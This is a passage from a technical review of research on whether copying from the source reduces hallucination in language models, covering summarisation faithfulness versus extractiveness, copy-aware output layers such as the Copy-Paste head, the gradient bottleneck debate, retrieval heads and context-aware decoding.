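Copying sentences from the source is an easy way to make a summary faithful. In See and colleagues' tests, the first three sentences of each CNN/DailyMail article even scored higher on ROUGE-1 than their best network did, at 40.3 against 39.5. A layer that makes summaries more faithful only by making them more extractive is therefore less of an improvement than it seems, at least for readers who want the article condensed.

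Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, propose comparing systems at the same level of extractiveness. They measure extractiveness by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the source. They divide the training examples into four equal groups by the coverage of their reference summaries, and train a separate BART model on each group with no attempt to improve faithfulness. People judge how faithful each model's summaries are. The results give a curve showing how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of coverage, and a better method should lie above that curve.

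On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news article's first sentence, the four control models gave these results:

| Control model | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Rewording clearly reduces faithfulness, but not at a constant rate. Between the first two models, 10 more points of coverage came with almost 8 more points of faithfulness, while between the last two, 13 more points of coverage came with only 2.5 more points of faithfulness.

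Ladhak and colleagues then tested ordinary BART and the two training methods that Goyal and Durrett had compared: loss truncation, which skips the hardest examples, and training with DAE. They also built a selector that compares one summary from each control model and picks the least extractive one that a retrained FactCC classifies as faithful. The expected scores in the table below are linear interpolations between neighbouring control models at the same coverage.

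| Method | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Both existing methods beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but neither is above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the methods' improvement comes from copying more. On Gigaword, however, the extra coverage would account for only about half a point of the gain along the curve. The numbers support the weaker claim that training BART on only the more extractive examples could have done as well. With 200 articles per system, differences of a point or so could also be due to chance.

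None of these methods is a copy-aware layer. Chang and colleagues, Wan and colleagues and the SpanCopy study didn't compare their systems with such a curve, so the question remains open for all three. Extractiveness may explain part of their gains. Chang and colleagues note that their layers usually copy more words from the source. Ladhak and colleagues found that systems with higher coverage tended to get higher scores from FactCC, DAE and a third classifier, so the extra copying would tend to raise scores on the automatic measures.

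However, a comparison at equal coverage could be biased against a copy-aware layer, because correcting a name also raises coverage. One system in Maynez and colleagues' study wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." If it had written "Goldwin" instead of "Goldsmith", the coverage of this 11-word summary would have been nine percentage points lower. A layer that only corrected such names would look more extractive without copying any more of the article's phrasing. It would be fairer to measure coverage on the other words alone and count name errors separately.

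A summary can reword its article and still be faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments to pick the best of the four control models' summaries for each article, 98% of the judgments on the chosen summaries were "faithful". Their coverage was only 63.6%, well below ordinary BART's. For nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary, often with a fair amount of rewording.

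Choosing between finished summaries also improved faithfulness on XSum. Maynez and colleagues used a classifier to pick one of their four systems' summaries for each article, which raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%. This gain of almost five points is not far below HISTALIGN's seven. It required no change to any model's output layer, but it meant running four systems instead of one.

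## Do the benefits persist in larger models, and what causes them?

Almost all the experiments on names and summaries used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and even in that range the benefits shrink as models grow. On Wikipedia text, CPR lowered perplexity by 2.7% for the smallest GPT-2 but only 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium. On ambiguous sentences like the jester's, HISTALIGN gained 13.5 points with the smallest GPT-2 and 6.8 with GPT-2 Large. Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller embedding spaces are more crowded, so a wrong word is more likely to lie between two right ones.

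### Signs from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2

Chang and colleagues couldn't add their layers to a very large model, but they examined GPT-3.5's next-word probabilities. For the jester's sentence, GPT-3.5 gave "woman" a probability of about 67% and "queen" only a small one. For the prompt that ends "I pick up the", it gave "phone" a low probability but gave one of the listed objects a much higher probability than the others, and reordering the list could change which object that was.

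They conclude that increasing model size reduces the softmax bottleneck but doesn't remove it. The lopsided probabilities fit that view, since a model that can't divide its probability between two words has to favour one. But the cause could also be a bias toward words in certain positions on a list, and these probes can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the remaining fault isn't hallucination, because "woman" and the listed objects are all in the context.

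Wan and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on the ambiguous sentences. Before training on them, it never ranked both correct words among its ten most probable. After ordinary fine-tuning without a cache, it scored 100%. This score would be impossible if the embeddings formed an exact parallelogram, so either Llama-2's embeddings were already far enough from that pattern or fine-tuning moved them away from it.

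Llama-2's table of log-probabilities for these sentences had a rank of 3,332, below its hidden size of 4,096, and Wan and colleagues argue from this that the bottleneck persists. But the same measurement gave 762 for the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden size is 768, and 1,280 for GPT-2 Large, whose hidden size is also 1,280. The GPT-2 models were at or near their limit, while Llama-2 was well below its own, at least on these simple sentences.

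The cache also had no room to improve Llama-2's results. When Wan and colleagues trained the model with the older TRIME method, the cache alone never ranked the correct words in its top ten, presumably because the ordinary output layer already solved the task. HISTALIGN's extra loss made the cache learn the task too, and the cache alone then scored 100%.

### Training with a copying head from the start

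A better way to test the effect of model size is to train each model with and without a copying component. Godey and Artzi did this in *Copy-Paste Language Models* at 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. At each size, the two versions differed only in the Copy-Paste head, the gated pointer that works beside the LM head.

They also varied how much context the attention layers could use. Every layer attends to the whole context in the full-attention models and to only the last 256 tokens in the sliding-window models below. The hybrids mix both kinds of layer. The table gives perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, the training dataset, without and with the head.

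| Attention | 135 million parameters | Reduction | 1.7 billion parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.33 → 15.83 | 3.1% | 9.17 → 9.06 | 1.2% |
| Hybrid | 16.37 → 15.84 | 3.2% | 9.20 → 9.06 | 1.5% |
| Sliding window | 16.89 → 16.02 | 5.2% | 9.65 → 9.24 | 4.2% |

The head helped at both sizes, and at 135 million parameters the gains were at least 15 times the variation between training runs. With full attention, the percentage gain at 1.7 billion parameters was less than half the gain at 135 million. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also trained on ten times as much text and were tested on different documents, but the smaller gain is consistent with the trend in GPT-2.

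The head made training more efficient. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention and the head reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast, using about a fifth less text. With a sliding window, it needed half as much text as the ordinary model.

The head helped more on unfamiliar text. On documents extracted from PDFs, it lowered the perplexity of the 1.7-billion-parameter models by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Godey and Artzi also tested the 135-million-parameter models, which were trained only on English, in five other languages. Perplexity fell by 14% to 22%, compared with about 2% on general English web text. They attribute this to copying being more useful when a model is worse at predicting what comes next. This would also explain why the gain shrinks with size, since larger models predict better. Rare surnames may be hard to predict in the same way as foreign words, so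 the head might still help with unfamiliar names in a large model, but Godey and Artzi did not measure names separately.

### Finding things in the context

Three other sets of tests used the 1.7-billion-parameter models. All figures are percentages, without and with the head.

| Attention | LAMBADA | Six other standard tests (average) | Finding a number in long text | Five tests after fine-tuning (average) |
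|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 44.5 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 65.8 | 49.7 → 54.8 | 24.2 → 26.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.7 → 46.9 | 65.3 → 65.2 | 58.2 → 83.6 | 24.3 → 25.5 |
| Sliding window | 42.5 → 46.4 | 64.8 → 65.2 | 14.3 → 99.4 | 18.9 → 24.0 |

The head improved scores on LAMBADA, where the missing last word often appears earlier in the passage, but hardly changed scores on the other six tests, which mostly cover common sense and school science.

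For the long-text test, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit "magic number" in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. Without the head, the sliding-window model retrieved the number only when it was within the last 256 tokens, but with the head it did so almost every time at every length. The full-attention and hybrid models already scored close to 100% without the head up to 4,000 tokens, the length they were trained on. At 8,000 tokens, the head raised the full-attention model's score from 48% to 84%, but from 16,000 tokens on, that model failed completely with or without it. The head therefore helped most when a model's attention couldn't reach the number, so a model whose attention already covers a whole news article has much less to gain.

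Another benchmark, RULER, includes harder versions in which the text contains several such numbers, each with its own label, and the model must return the right one. At 4,000 tokens, the head raised the score on the easiest version from 62% to 67% with full attention and from 62% to 90% in the hybrid. On the two hardest versions, no model scored above 9%, with or without the head. Writing "Sadiq Khan" where "Zac Goldsmith" belongs is the same kind of error, because the model could copy either name and has to choose between them.

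The Copy-Paste head can also carry information by itself. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned the models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, while hiding the documents from the attention layers so that the models could access them only through the head. With five irrelevant paragraphs added, these models kept 90% to 97% of their accuracy.

The models with the Copy-Paste head also developed fewer induction heads, the attention heads that copy by matching earlier text. Godey and Artzi gave the models a random sequence of 64 tokens twice and counted 13 to 15 induction heads in the ordinary models, but four in those with the Copy-Paste head. When the repeated sequence was 1,024 tokens long, the ordinary full-attention model predicted the second copy worse than random guessing would, while the version with the Copy-Paste head predicted it almost perfectly. Attention layers are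 evidently less reliable at copying than the existence of induction heads suggests, at least for long random sequences, which are unlike names in ordinary text.

### Fine-tuning and summaries

After instruction fine-tuning, the head improved 14 of the 15 scores on mathematics, programming and instruction-following. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the share that the full-attention model solved within four attempts from 28.9% to 33.1%. Godey and Artzi expected such gains because step-by-step solutions and code often repeat earlier numbers and variables.

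The results for summarisation were more mixed. LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, scores summaries by their word overlap with a reference.

| Model | Government reports | Meetings | Groups of news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, before fine-tuning | 16.6 → 11.0 | 7.8 → 6.2 | 11.1 → 13.2 |
| Hybrid, before fine-tuning | 10.5 → 15.9 | 4.7 → 10.9 | 10.0 → 15.1 |
| Sliding window, before fine-tuning | 5.5 → 9.1 | 5.6 → 11.1 | 8.1 → 12.1 |
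| Full attention, after fine-tuning | 22.2 → 24.7 | 20.5 → 19.8 | 19.0 → 22.5 |
| Hybrid, after fine-tuning | 22.1 → 24.8 | 20.2 → 19.0 | 14.8 → 18.0 |
| Sliding window, after fine-tuning | 13.7 → 18.6 | 19.3 → 20.5 | 12.4 → 14.7 |

The scores before fine-tuning are so low that they may mainly reflect whether a model wrote a summary at all. After fine-tuning, the head helped every model on government reports and news, but it did not help the full-attention and hybrid models on meetings. On SAMSum's chat dialogues, it raised the fine-tuned full-attention model's score from 27.7 to 30.4 but lowered the sliding-window model's from 17.2 to 6.2.

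Godey and Artzi show that a copying head still improves prediction and retrieval at 1.7 billion parameters, but they did not measure hallucination rates. They did not count invented names, compare summaries with their sources, or use a classifier such as FactCC. The claim that such layers reduce hallucination still depends on experiments with the smaller GPT-2, T5 and BART models.

### The 2023 layers, trained from scratch

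Godey and Artzi also trained 135-million-parameter models with versions of the layers from Chang and colleagues. The table gives perplexity with full attention.

| Output layer | FineWeb-Edu | PDF documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 16.34 | 14.25 |
| Reranker only | 16.58 | 14.28 |
| Context partition | 16.25 | 13.88 |
| Context partition and pointer | 16.19 | 13.64 |
| CPR (context, pointer and reranker) | 16.33 | 13.75 |
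| Pointer with a separate gate | 15.94 | 13.39 |
| CopyNet-style shared softmax | 15.88 | 13.32 |
| Copy-Paste head | 15.85 | 13.31 |

The reranker made predictions worse. Without it, the context partition and pointer achieved just under a third of the Copy-Paste head's gain on FineWeb-Edu and about two thirds on the PDF documents.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2023 layers, because Godey and Artzi used one reranker instead of two and left out the enlarged input. In the smallest GPT-2, that input had lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.26 with a pointer sentinel and by 0.20 with an ordinary softmax. Because it helped the ordinary softmax nearly as much, its absence probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

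### More expressive, or easier to train?

Chang and colleagues think pointers help because they let the model express distributions that a single hidden state can't. Their main evidence is the context partition, which doesn't use earlier hidden states. If pointers worked by using those states, the partition should do much worse, but in the smallest GPT-2 its perplexity on Wikipedia (23.56) was close to that of the pointer sentinel (23.53) and the pointer-generator (23.43).

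This near-tie disappeared when Godey and Artzi trained models from scratch. On FineWeb-Edu, the context partition gained 0.09 points and the pointer with a separate gate gained 0.40. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, started from a GPT-2 already trained with an ordinary output layer. A pointer added that late would have less effect if it mainly changes what the rest of the network learns.

Godey and Artzi prefer this explanation, which builds on their earlier paper *Lost in Backpropagation*. After each prediction, training computes an error for every token's logit. The error is the token's predicted probability, minus one if the token was correct. To correct the rest of the network, training multiplies each token's error by the token's embedding and adds up the results. This compresses about 50,000 errors into a few hundred numbers, and errors that cancel out in the sum never reach the earlier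 layers.

The royal parallelogram gives an extreme example. Add a third number to each embedding, initially zero:

man = (0, 0, 0), woman = (1, 0, 0), king = (0, 1, 0), queen = (1, 1, 0)

With a hidden state of (0, 0, 1), all four words have a probability of 25%. Suppose that "king" and "woman" are each correct half the time. The average errors are then −0.25 for "king" and "woman" and +0.25 for "man" and "queen". The correction for the hidden state is

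−0.25 × woman − 0.25 × king + 0.25 × man + 0.25 × queen = (0, 0, 0)

Half the probability is on wrong words, but the earlier layers receive no correction at all.

In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the error vector that the output layer can't pass back has 95% to 99% of the full vector's length. The part that gets through is perpendicular to the lost part, so by Pythagoras's theorem it has 14% to 31% of the full length, rather than 1% to 5%. Godey and Artzi's measure of how well the surviving part aligns with the full error, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, is consistent with this.

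They then trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers, but narrowed the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest output layer reached the final loss of the model with the narrowest 16 times as fast. The average score on six benchmarks rose by 8.3 points between 32 and 1,024 dimensions, but by only 0.4 points between 1,024 and 4,096.

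Their other test was SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. An output layer can express the right answer for any vocabulary size, but a transformer with a hidden size of 576 learned less well as the vocabulary grew, and at 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried.

A Copy-Paste head adds another path for errors to travel back into the network. It chooses among positions in the context, at most a few thousand, so it has fewer errors to compress. Godey and Artzi found that it preserves up to 85% of the error vector's length at early positions. Models with the head also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size tested, up to 512,000 symbols.

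Two further experiments with the 135-million-parameter model tested the explanation more directly. In the first, Godey and Artzi let the head learn and contribute to predictions but blocked its error signal from reaching the rest of the network. Perplexity fell from 16.34 to 16.22, compared with 15.85 for the normal head, so about a quarter of the gain remained. The model also used the head far less, giving the copy token an average probability of 4.6%, compared with 21% normally.

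In the second, they trained models on bytes instead of tokens. The byte vocabulary has 257 entries, fewer than the 576 numbers in the hidden state, so the output layer can express any distribution and passes every error back. The head then gave no improvement, although the model copied about as much as before.

### Is the compression harmful?

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts that the compression exists but argues that no one has shown it to be harmful. The article appeared in August, two months before the Copy-Paste head, so it addresses only *Lost in Backpropagation*.

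One objection is that the missing errors are still useful because they train the output embeddings. In the royal example, the layer changes each token's embedding by that token's error times the hidden state. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the embedding's third number is 0.25 for "king" and "woman" and −0.25 for "man" and "queen". The probabilities of "king" and "woman" each rise from 25% to 31%, and the embeddings no longer form an exact parallelogram. When Murugan removed this part of the error from the embeddings' updates in a small byte-level model, the loss rose by 0.63, more than in any other experiment on that model.

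Murugan also points out that a narrower output layer both compresses the errors more and limits what the model can express. To separate these effects, Murugan kept the full output layer for predictions and halved only the number of independent directions in the signal sent back. Each figure below is the increase in loss, averaged over five training runs.

| Change | Byte-level model, hidden size 32 | Token-level model, hidden size 96 |
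|---|---|---|
| Half as many directions in the returned signal | +0.063 | +0.059 |
| Output layer itself half as wide | +0.144 | +0.180 |

Narrowing the whole layer did more damage, so the 2-billion-parameter experiment can't show how much of its effect came from the returned signal. But the returned signal alone accounts for a third to almost half of the damage in Murugan's models. Murugan adds that removing directions that normally get through doesn't show that a model would benefit from receiving those that don't. Several attempts to send the missing errors back by another route failed to beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi had also tried a few remedies before the Copy-Paste head, all of which slowed training.

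Murugan's criticism of SpamLang is the most damaging. Godey and Artzi had estimated that the model would see each symbol about 300 times even with the largest vocabulary. But each sequence repeats one symbol 64 times, so the training data contained only about five separate sequences per symbol. A larger vocabulary therefore also meant less varied training data for each symbol. Murugan tested the effect of variety in a simplified version where each symbol always occurred 128 times. The model was 100% accurate when those occurrences came from 128 separate examples, but 26.6% accurate when they came from two examples of 64 repetitions each.

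The simplified task isn't quite the same as SpamLang, since the model had to learn an arbitrary partner for each symbol and couldn't just copy. In SpamLang, a transformer could in principle learn the general rule "repeat the last token" from other symbols. Murugan has shown that the SpamLang result has another possible explanation, but not that it is the right one.

Another of Murugan's tests, which added up to 3,840 output tokens that were never correct, is less convincing. The loss stayed the same, but a model can quickly learn to give such tokens almost no probability, after which they produce almost no error. The test doesn't cover the case that is difficult for a real model, where many words are plausible.

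All these models were tiny. The largest had 2.26 million parameters and trained on 1.23 million tokens. However, its vocabulary was 85 times as large as its hidden dimension, the same ratio as in Godey and Artzi's 135-million-parameter model, so the degree of compression was realistic.

### What survives the criticism

The gains from the Copy-Paste head were measured by directly comparing trained models, so they don't depend on this dispute. The head also beat the previous record by 11.3% in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's training settings are heavily tuned, so the gain probably isn't just due to a poorly tuned baseline.

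SpamLang is no longer good evidence for a harmful gradient bottleneck. The Copy-Paste head's success on it adds little evidence, because a pointer can solve the task by always copying from the previous position, without a better training signal or many examples of each symbol.

The byte-level result is more useful because it suggests that the head's benefit depends on having a vocabulary larger than the hidden state. But using bytes removes both the limit on expression and the compression of errors, so the result can't distinguish Chang and colleagues' explanation from Godey and Artzi's. Using bytes also changes the task. Each training sequence held 2,048 bytes, about a quarter as much text as 2,048 tokens, so there were fewer earlier words to copy.

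The experiment that blocked the head's errors holds up best, because it kept the prediction formula and changed only what the rest of the network learned from. It is close to the kind of test Murugan asks for, though it used only one model size and one training run per version. It shows that most of the gain appears only when the rest of the network can adapt to the head.

It is less clear why this adaptation helps. The network may learn better in general because it receives a fuller signal, or it may only need to store information in a form that the pointer can use. Godey and Artzi found that the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the head also predicted tokens better when the probability of copying was close to zero, which supports a general improvement. But the head also takes over work from the induction heads, which could free the other layers for different tasks.

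Another of their results doesn't fit the idea that the gain comes from a wider return path. They shortened the head's queries and keys to 64 numbers in a sliding-window model, and perplexity stayed within 0.02 points of the other settings, which went up to 2,048. Shorter vectors should compress the head's errors much more. If they behave like random ones, as Godey and Artzi found for the standard head, about 18% of the error's length would get through at the 2,048th position, compared with 53% for the standard 576 numbers. Godey and Artzi present the short vectors as a way to save memory, but the result also suggests that the amount of error getting through doesn't determine the gain.

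Expressiveness probably explains part of the benefit. The head still gained 0.12 points when its errors were blocked from reaching the network, similar to the gains from the context partition alone (0.09) and with a pointer (0.15). The rest seems to come from training the network and the head together, though it is unclear why this helps.

Attaching a cache to a finished 1.7-billion-parameter model had almost no effect, whereas Chang and colleagues got gains from a pretrained GPT-2 by training it further. To get the full benefit, developers may need to include the copy-aware output layer from the start of pretraining, which takes far more compute for a large model than fine-tuning.

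## Do current language models hallucinate less when they copy more?

Nearly all current models have an ordinary output layer, but developers can still make a trained model copy more by strengthening the attention heads that copy, fine-tuning the model on answers that quote the source, or changing how it picks tokens. These methods work best when the answer is in the source and the model would otherwise rely on memory. They help little when the source is ambiguous, and they can make a model repeat the source's mistakes.

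Large models already copy a great deal from their prompts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-word sequences in models' reasoning about long mathematics problems that also appear in the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for Claude to 43.7% for the open model Qwen3.5-9B. With 64,000 tokens, it reached 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. The paper treats this copying as a fault and describes training models to copy less.

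### Switching off the heads that copy

Induction heads copy by continuing a sequence that has started to repeat. To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the right words without such a repetition to follow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that do this. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. For example, one hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

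A head gets credit for a token in the hidden sentence if it attends most strongly to that token in the text while the model writes it. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens it gets credit for, so nine tokens out of ten give 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called every head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In open models from four families, only 3% to 6% of the heads qualified.

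They then switched off the retrieval heads, starting with the strongest. At first the model gave only part of the answer, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads off, it wrote fluently that the best thing to do was go to the beach. Once 50 retrieval heads were off, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the test. Switching off 50 random heads did far less damage. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1%, while switching off random heads had no significant effect. When a model answered general-knowledge questions directly from memory, switching off either kind of head made little difference.

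This is good evidence that losing the ability to copy causes a model to invent, but an intact model might not invent less if it copied more. In some of the intact models' errors, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information, so stronger retrieval might have helped. In others, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, so stronger copying would probably have made the answers worse.

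### Finding the passage and losing it again

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. They focused on cases where the documents were correct but the model still made errors. They used RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model responses in which people marked the unsupported words.

Each response received two scores. The external context score measures how closely the response follows the source tokens that the attention heads focus on. For each generated token and head, it averages the final hidden states of the 10% of source tokens that get the most attention and compares the average with the generated token's hidden state. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's prediction. These layers alternate with the attention layers and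 store much of what a model learned in training. The score compares the predictions that the output layer gives when applied to the hidden state just before and just after a feed-forward layer. If the probability of "Goldsmith" drops from 60% to 20% and "Johnson" takes its place, the score is high.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher context score in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated ones. The first result is partly built into the measure, since a response that repeats its source will resemble it. Sun and colleagues therefore also scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Truthful responses became much less probable after either change than after the same change to neighbouring heads or layers. But they didn't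 count how many hallucinations the altered model wrote.

In one of their checks, Llama-2-7B's attention had found the relevant passage in 77.5% of the cases where the model hallucinated, according to GPT-4o, and the model lost the information later. An output layer too narrow to express the right distribution could cause this. So could a feed-forward layer that overwrites the name, or attention heads that suppress copying, which is the explanation Sun and colleagues suggest. The check doesn't show which of these was the cause.

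ReDeEP also detects hallucinations by adding up the scores of the most relevant feed-forward layers and subtracting the scores of the copying heads. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random truthful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Dolly is a second collection with accurate source documents.

| Model | RAGTruth: best rival | ReDeEP | Dolly: best rival | ReDeEP |
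|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.795 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.721 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.704 | 0.735 |

These are the better results of ReDeEP's two versions. The lead on RAGTruth is small. (Four of the weaker rivals have identical scores for both Llama-2 models, which looks like a copying error in the paper.)

A related method uses the detector during generation. When a token's score is too high, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers. The resulting answers received somewhat higher truthfulness ratings from GPT-4o. This is closer to the test we want because it increases copying in an intact model, but it also reduces the influence of memory, so either change could explain the higher ratings.

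### Training a model to quote

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to build their answers from pieces of the source. They measure copying with two numbers, where f is a copied fragment and A is the answer:

coverage = Σ |f| / |A|

density = Σ |f|² / |A|

Suppose a ten-word answer contains six copied words. Coverage is 0.6 wherever those words come from. Density is 0.6 if they come from six different places, and 3.6 if they form one unbroken phrase.

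Long and colleagues started from the observation that, among six models whose answers to 839 questions are included in RAGTruth, those that copied more had fewer hallucinated words. This is weak evidence because there are only six models, and a more capable model could both quote more and make fewer mistakes for unrelated reasons.

A better test varies how much the same model copies. Long and colleagues wrote three prompts to do this. The first has the model select and order sentences from the source without rewriting them. The second also lets it write short links between the sentences. The third has it revise a draft for up to five rounds, following a reviewer's comments. All three produced more copying than a plain instruction to answer strictly from the context. For DeepSeek-V3, the average faithfulness score rose from 71.9 with the plain instruction to 91.0 with the first prompt. However,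 the scores come from trained classifiers, which will rate most sentences copied word for word from the source as faithful.

A judge model compared answers in pairs, looking for distorted information and false connections between facts. The prompt with linking sentences did worse than the plain instruction in three of the four models tested, even though it led to more copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, its rating was 150 points lower, which on the usual Elo scale means losing about 70% of comparisons. A model can join two accurately quoted sentences with a "therefore" that the source doesn't support.

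To train their model, CopyPasteLLM, Long and colleagues collected six candidate answers to each of 365 questions, three from the copying prompts and three from ordinary ones. Automatic checks removed poor candidates, and a judge model ranked the rest. If the correct answer was known, the researchers added it to the end of the top-ranked candidate and added wrong answers to the other copying candidates. Preference training then raised the probability of the top-ranked candidate relative to the others.

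They tested the result on FaithEval and ConFiQA, whose passages contain deliberately false information. The figures show the percentage of answers that agree with the passage. For ConFiQA, the table uses the hardest set, in which every step of the reasoning is false, and leaves out a competing model trained on the same data.

| Base model | FaithEval: best rival | CopyPasteLLM | ConFiQA: best rival | CopyPasteLLM |
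|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1 | 89.3 | 39.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 92.6 | 15.5 | 83.5 |

The largest gaps are less impressive than they look, because they come from comparisons with only a prompt and a decoding method. Against other trained models, CopyPasteLLM's lead on ConFiQA was about five points. FaithEval also supplied 241 of the 365 training questions, so CopyPasteLLM had been trained on that kind of question, although not on the test questions themselves. With accurate passages, average accuracy across the three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%, so the training didn't just make them accept false claims.

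The copied examples contribute to this gain, since Llama-3.1-8B did worse when Long and colleagues trained it on ordinary answers only. But when they kept the copied examples and left out the added conclusions, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. A large part of the gain therefore depends on showing the model which conclusion to reach.

Long and colleagues conclude that training changed the model's confidence in its memory but not how it handles the context. They ran each model with and without the passage and compared the hidden states behind words from the passage with those behind words from memory. In two-dimensional plots, the states for passage words barely moved after training, while those for memory words moved a lot. But these plots show only that the states changed, not that the model became less confident in the memory words. Their own analysis of the logits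 found that the trained models used memory less, but also that they used the passage more and earlier. I read the evidence as a shift in the balance between the two, which training could produce by weakening the use of memory or by strengthening the use of the passage.

### What heavy copying costs

Quoted sentences don't always fit together. When Mistral-7B only reordered sentences, the perplexity of its answers, as measured by GPT-2, rose from 26.8 to 47.3, which means they read less naturally. When it also added links between the sentences, perplexity was 52.8. With repeated revision, perplexity was only 21.0, but this method takes several rounds of writing.

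A model can also copy without answering the question, which Long and colleagues call blind copying. CoCoLex, a decoding method designed for legal text, reached a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.84 and 10.5 for CopyPasteLLM. But CoCoLex's reasoning included the expected answer for only 17.9% of FaithEval questions, compared with 37.2% for CopyPasteLLM and 34.2% for an ordinary prompt, which led to much less copying.

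Copying also works better when the source text is clear. CopyPasteLLM raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6% on medical questions where experts had immediately agreed about what the text showed. Where the experts had first disagreed, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%.

The most serious drawback is that the model repeats errors in the source. FaithEval gives higher scores for this behaviour. A model that scores 92.8% on it will repeat a false scientific claim from the passage more than nine times out of ten. GPT-4o's reported score was only 47.5%, which counts as poor faithfulness but would often be better for someone given a document with errors.

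### Subtracting what the model already believed

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, needs no training. At each step the model predicts the next token twice, once with the source text and once without it. The method then combines the two sets of logits:

logit(v) = (1 + α) × logit with text − α × logit without text

A token's score rises if the text makes the token more likely. The score is p_with^(1+α) / p_without^α, where p_with and p_without are the token's probabilities with and without the text, and the scores are rescaled to add up to one. Van der Poel and colleagues' method uses the same idea, but with a separate language model and only when the summariser is uncertain.

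Suppose a model reads the Goldsmith article and has to name the Conservative candidate for mayor, but it remembers Boris Johnson from earlier elections. The probabilities in the first two columns are made up.

| Name | Without the article | With the article | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 80% | 50% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Goldsmith | 10% | 40% | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| Khan | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

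Shi and colleagues found large gains in models without instruction training. On passages with swapped names like those of Longpre and colleagues, LLaMA-30B gave the name in the passage 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. The 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, which has instruction training, gained much less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original passages, it fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

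In one example of context-aware decoding, the source is an article about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally, and the passage shown gives only his surname. Ordinary decoding invented a first name, producing "Westminister actor Pat Lally". Context-aware decoding left out the first name, which it couldn't copy, and produced "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel".

Context-aware decoding can also create errors. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage that names Michael Gambon. Models answered correctly with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. A hypothetical example shows how the formula can cause this. Suppose the passage lowers the probability of "Gambon" from 98% to 90% and, because it mentions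 the first actor, raises that of "Harris" from 0.1% to 5%. With α at 1, "Gambon" scores 0.83 and "Harris" scores 2.5. The method favors names whose probability the passage raises, and the probability of a name that was already almost certain can barely rise.

In another case, the passage indicated that Sam Elliott voiced a dinosaur. Ordinary decoding correctly gave his name, but context-aware decoding, which is meant to tie the model to its source, answered "Woody Harrelson", who isn't in the quoted passage.

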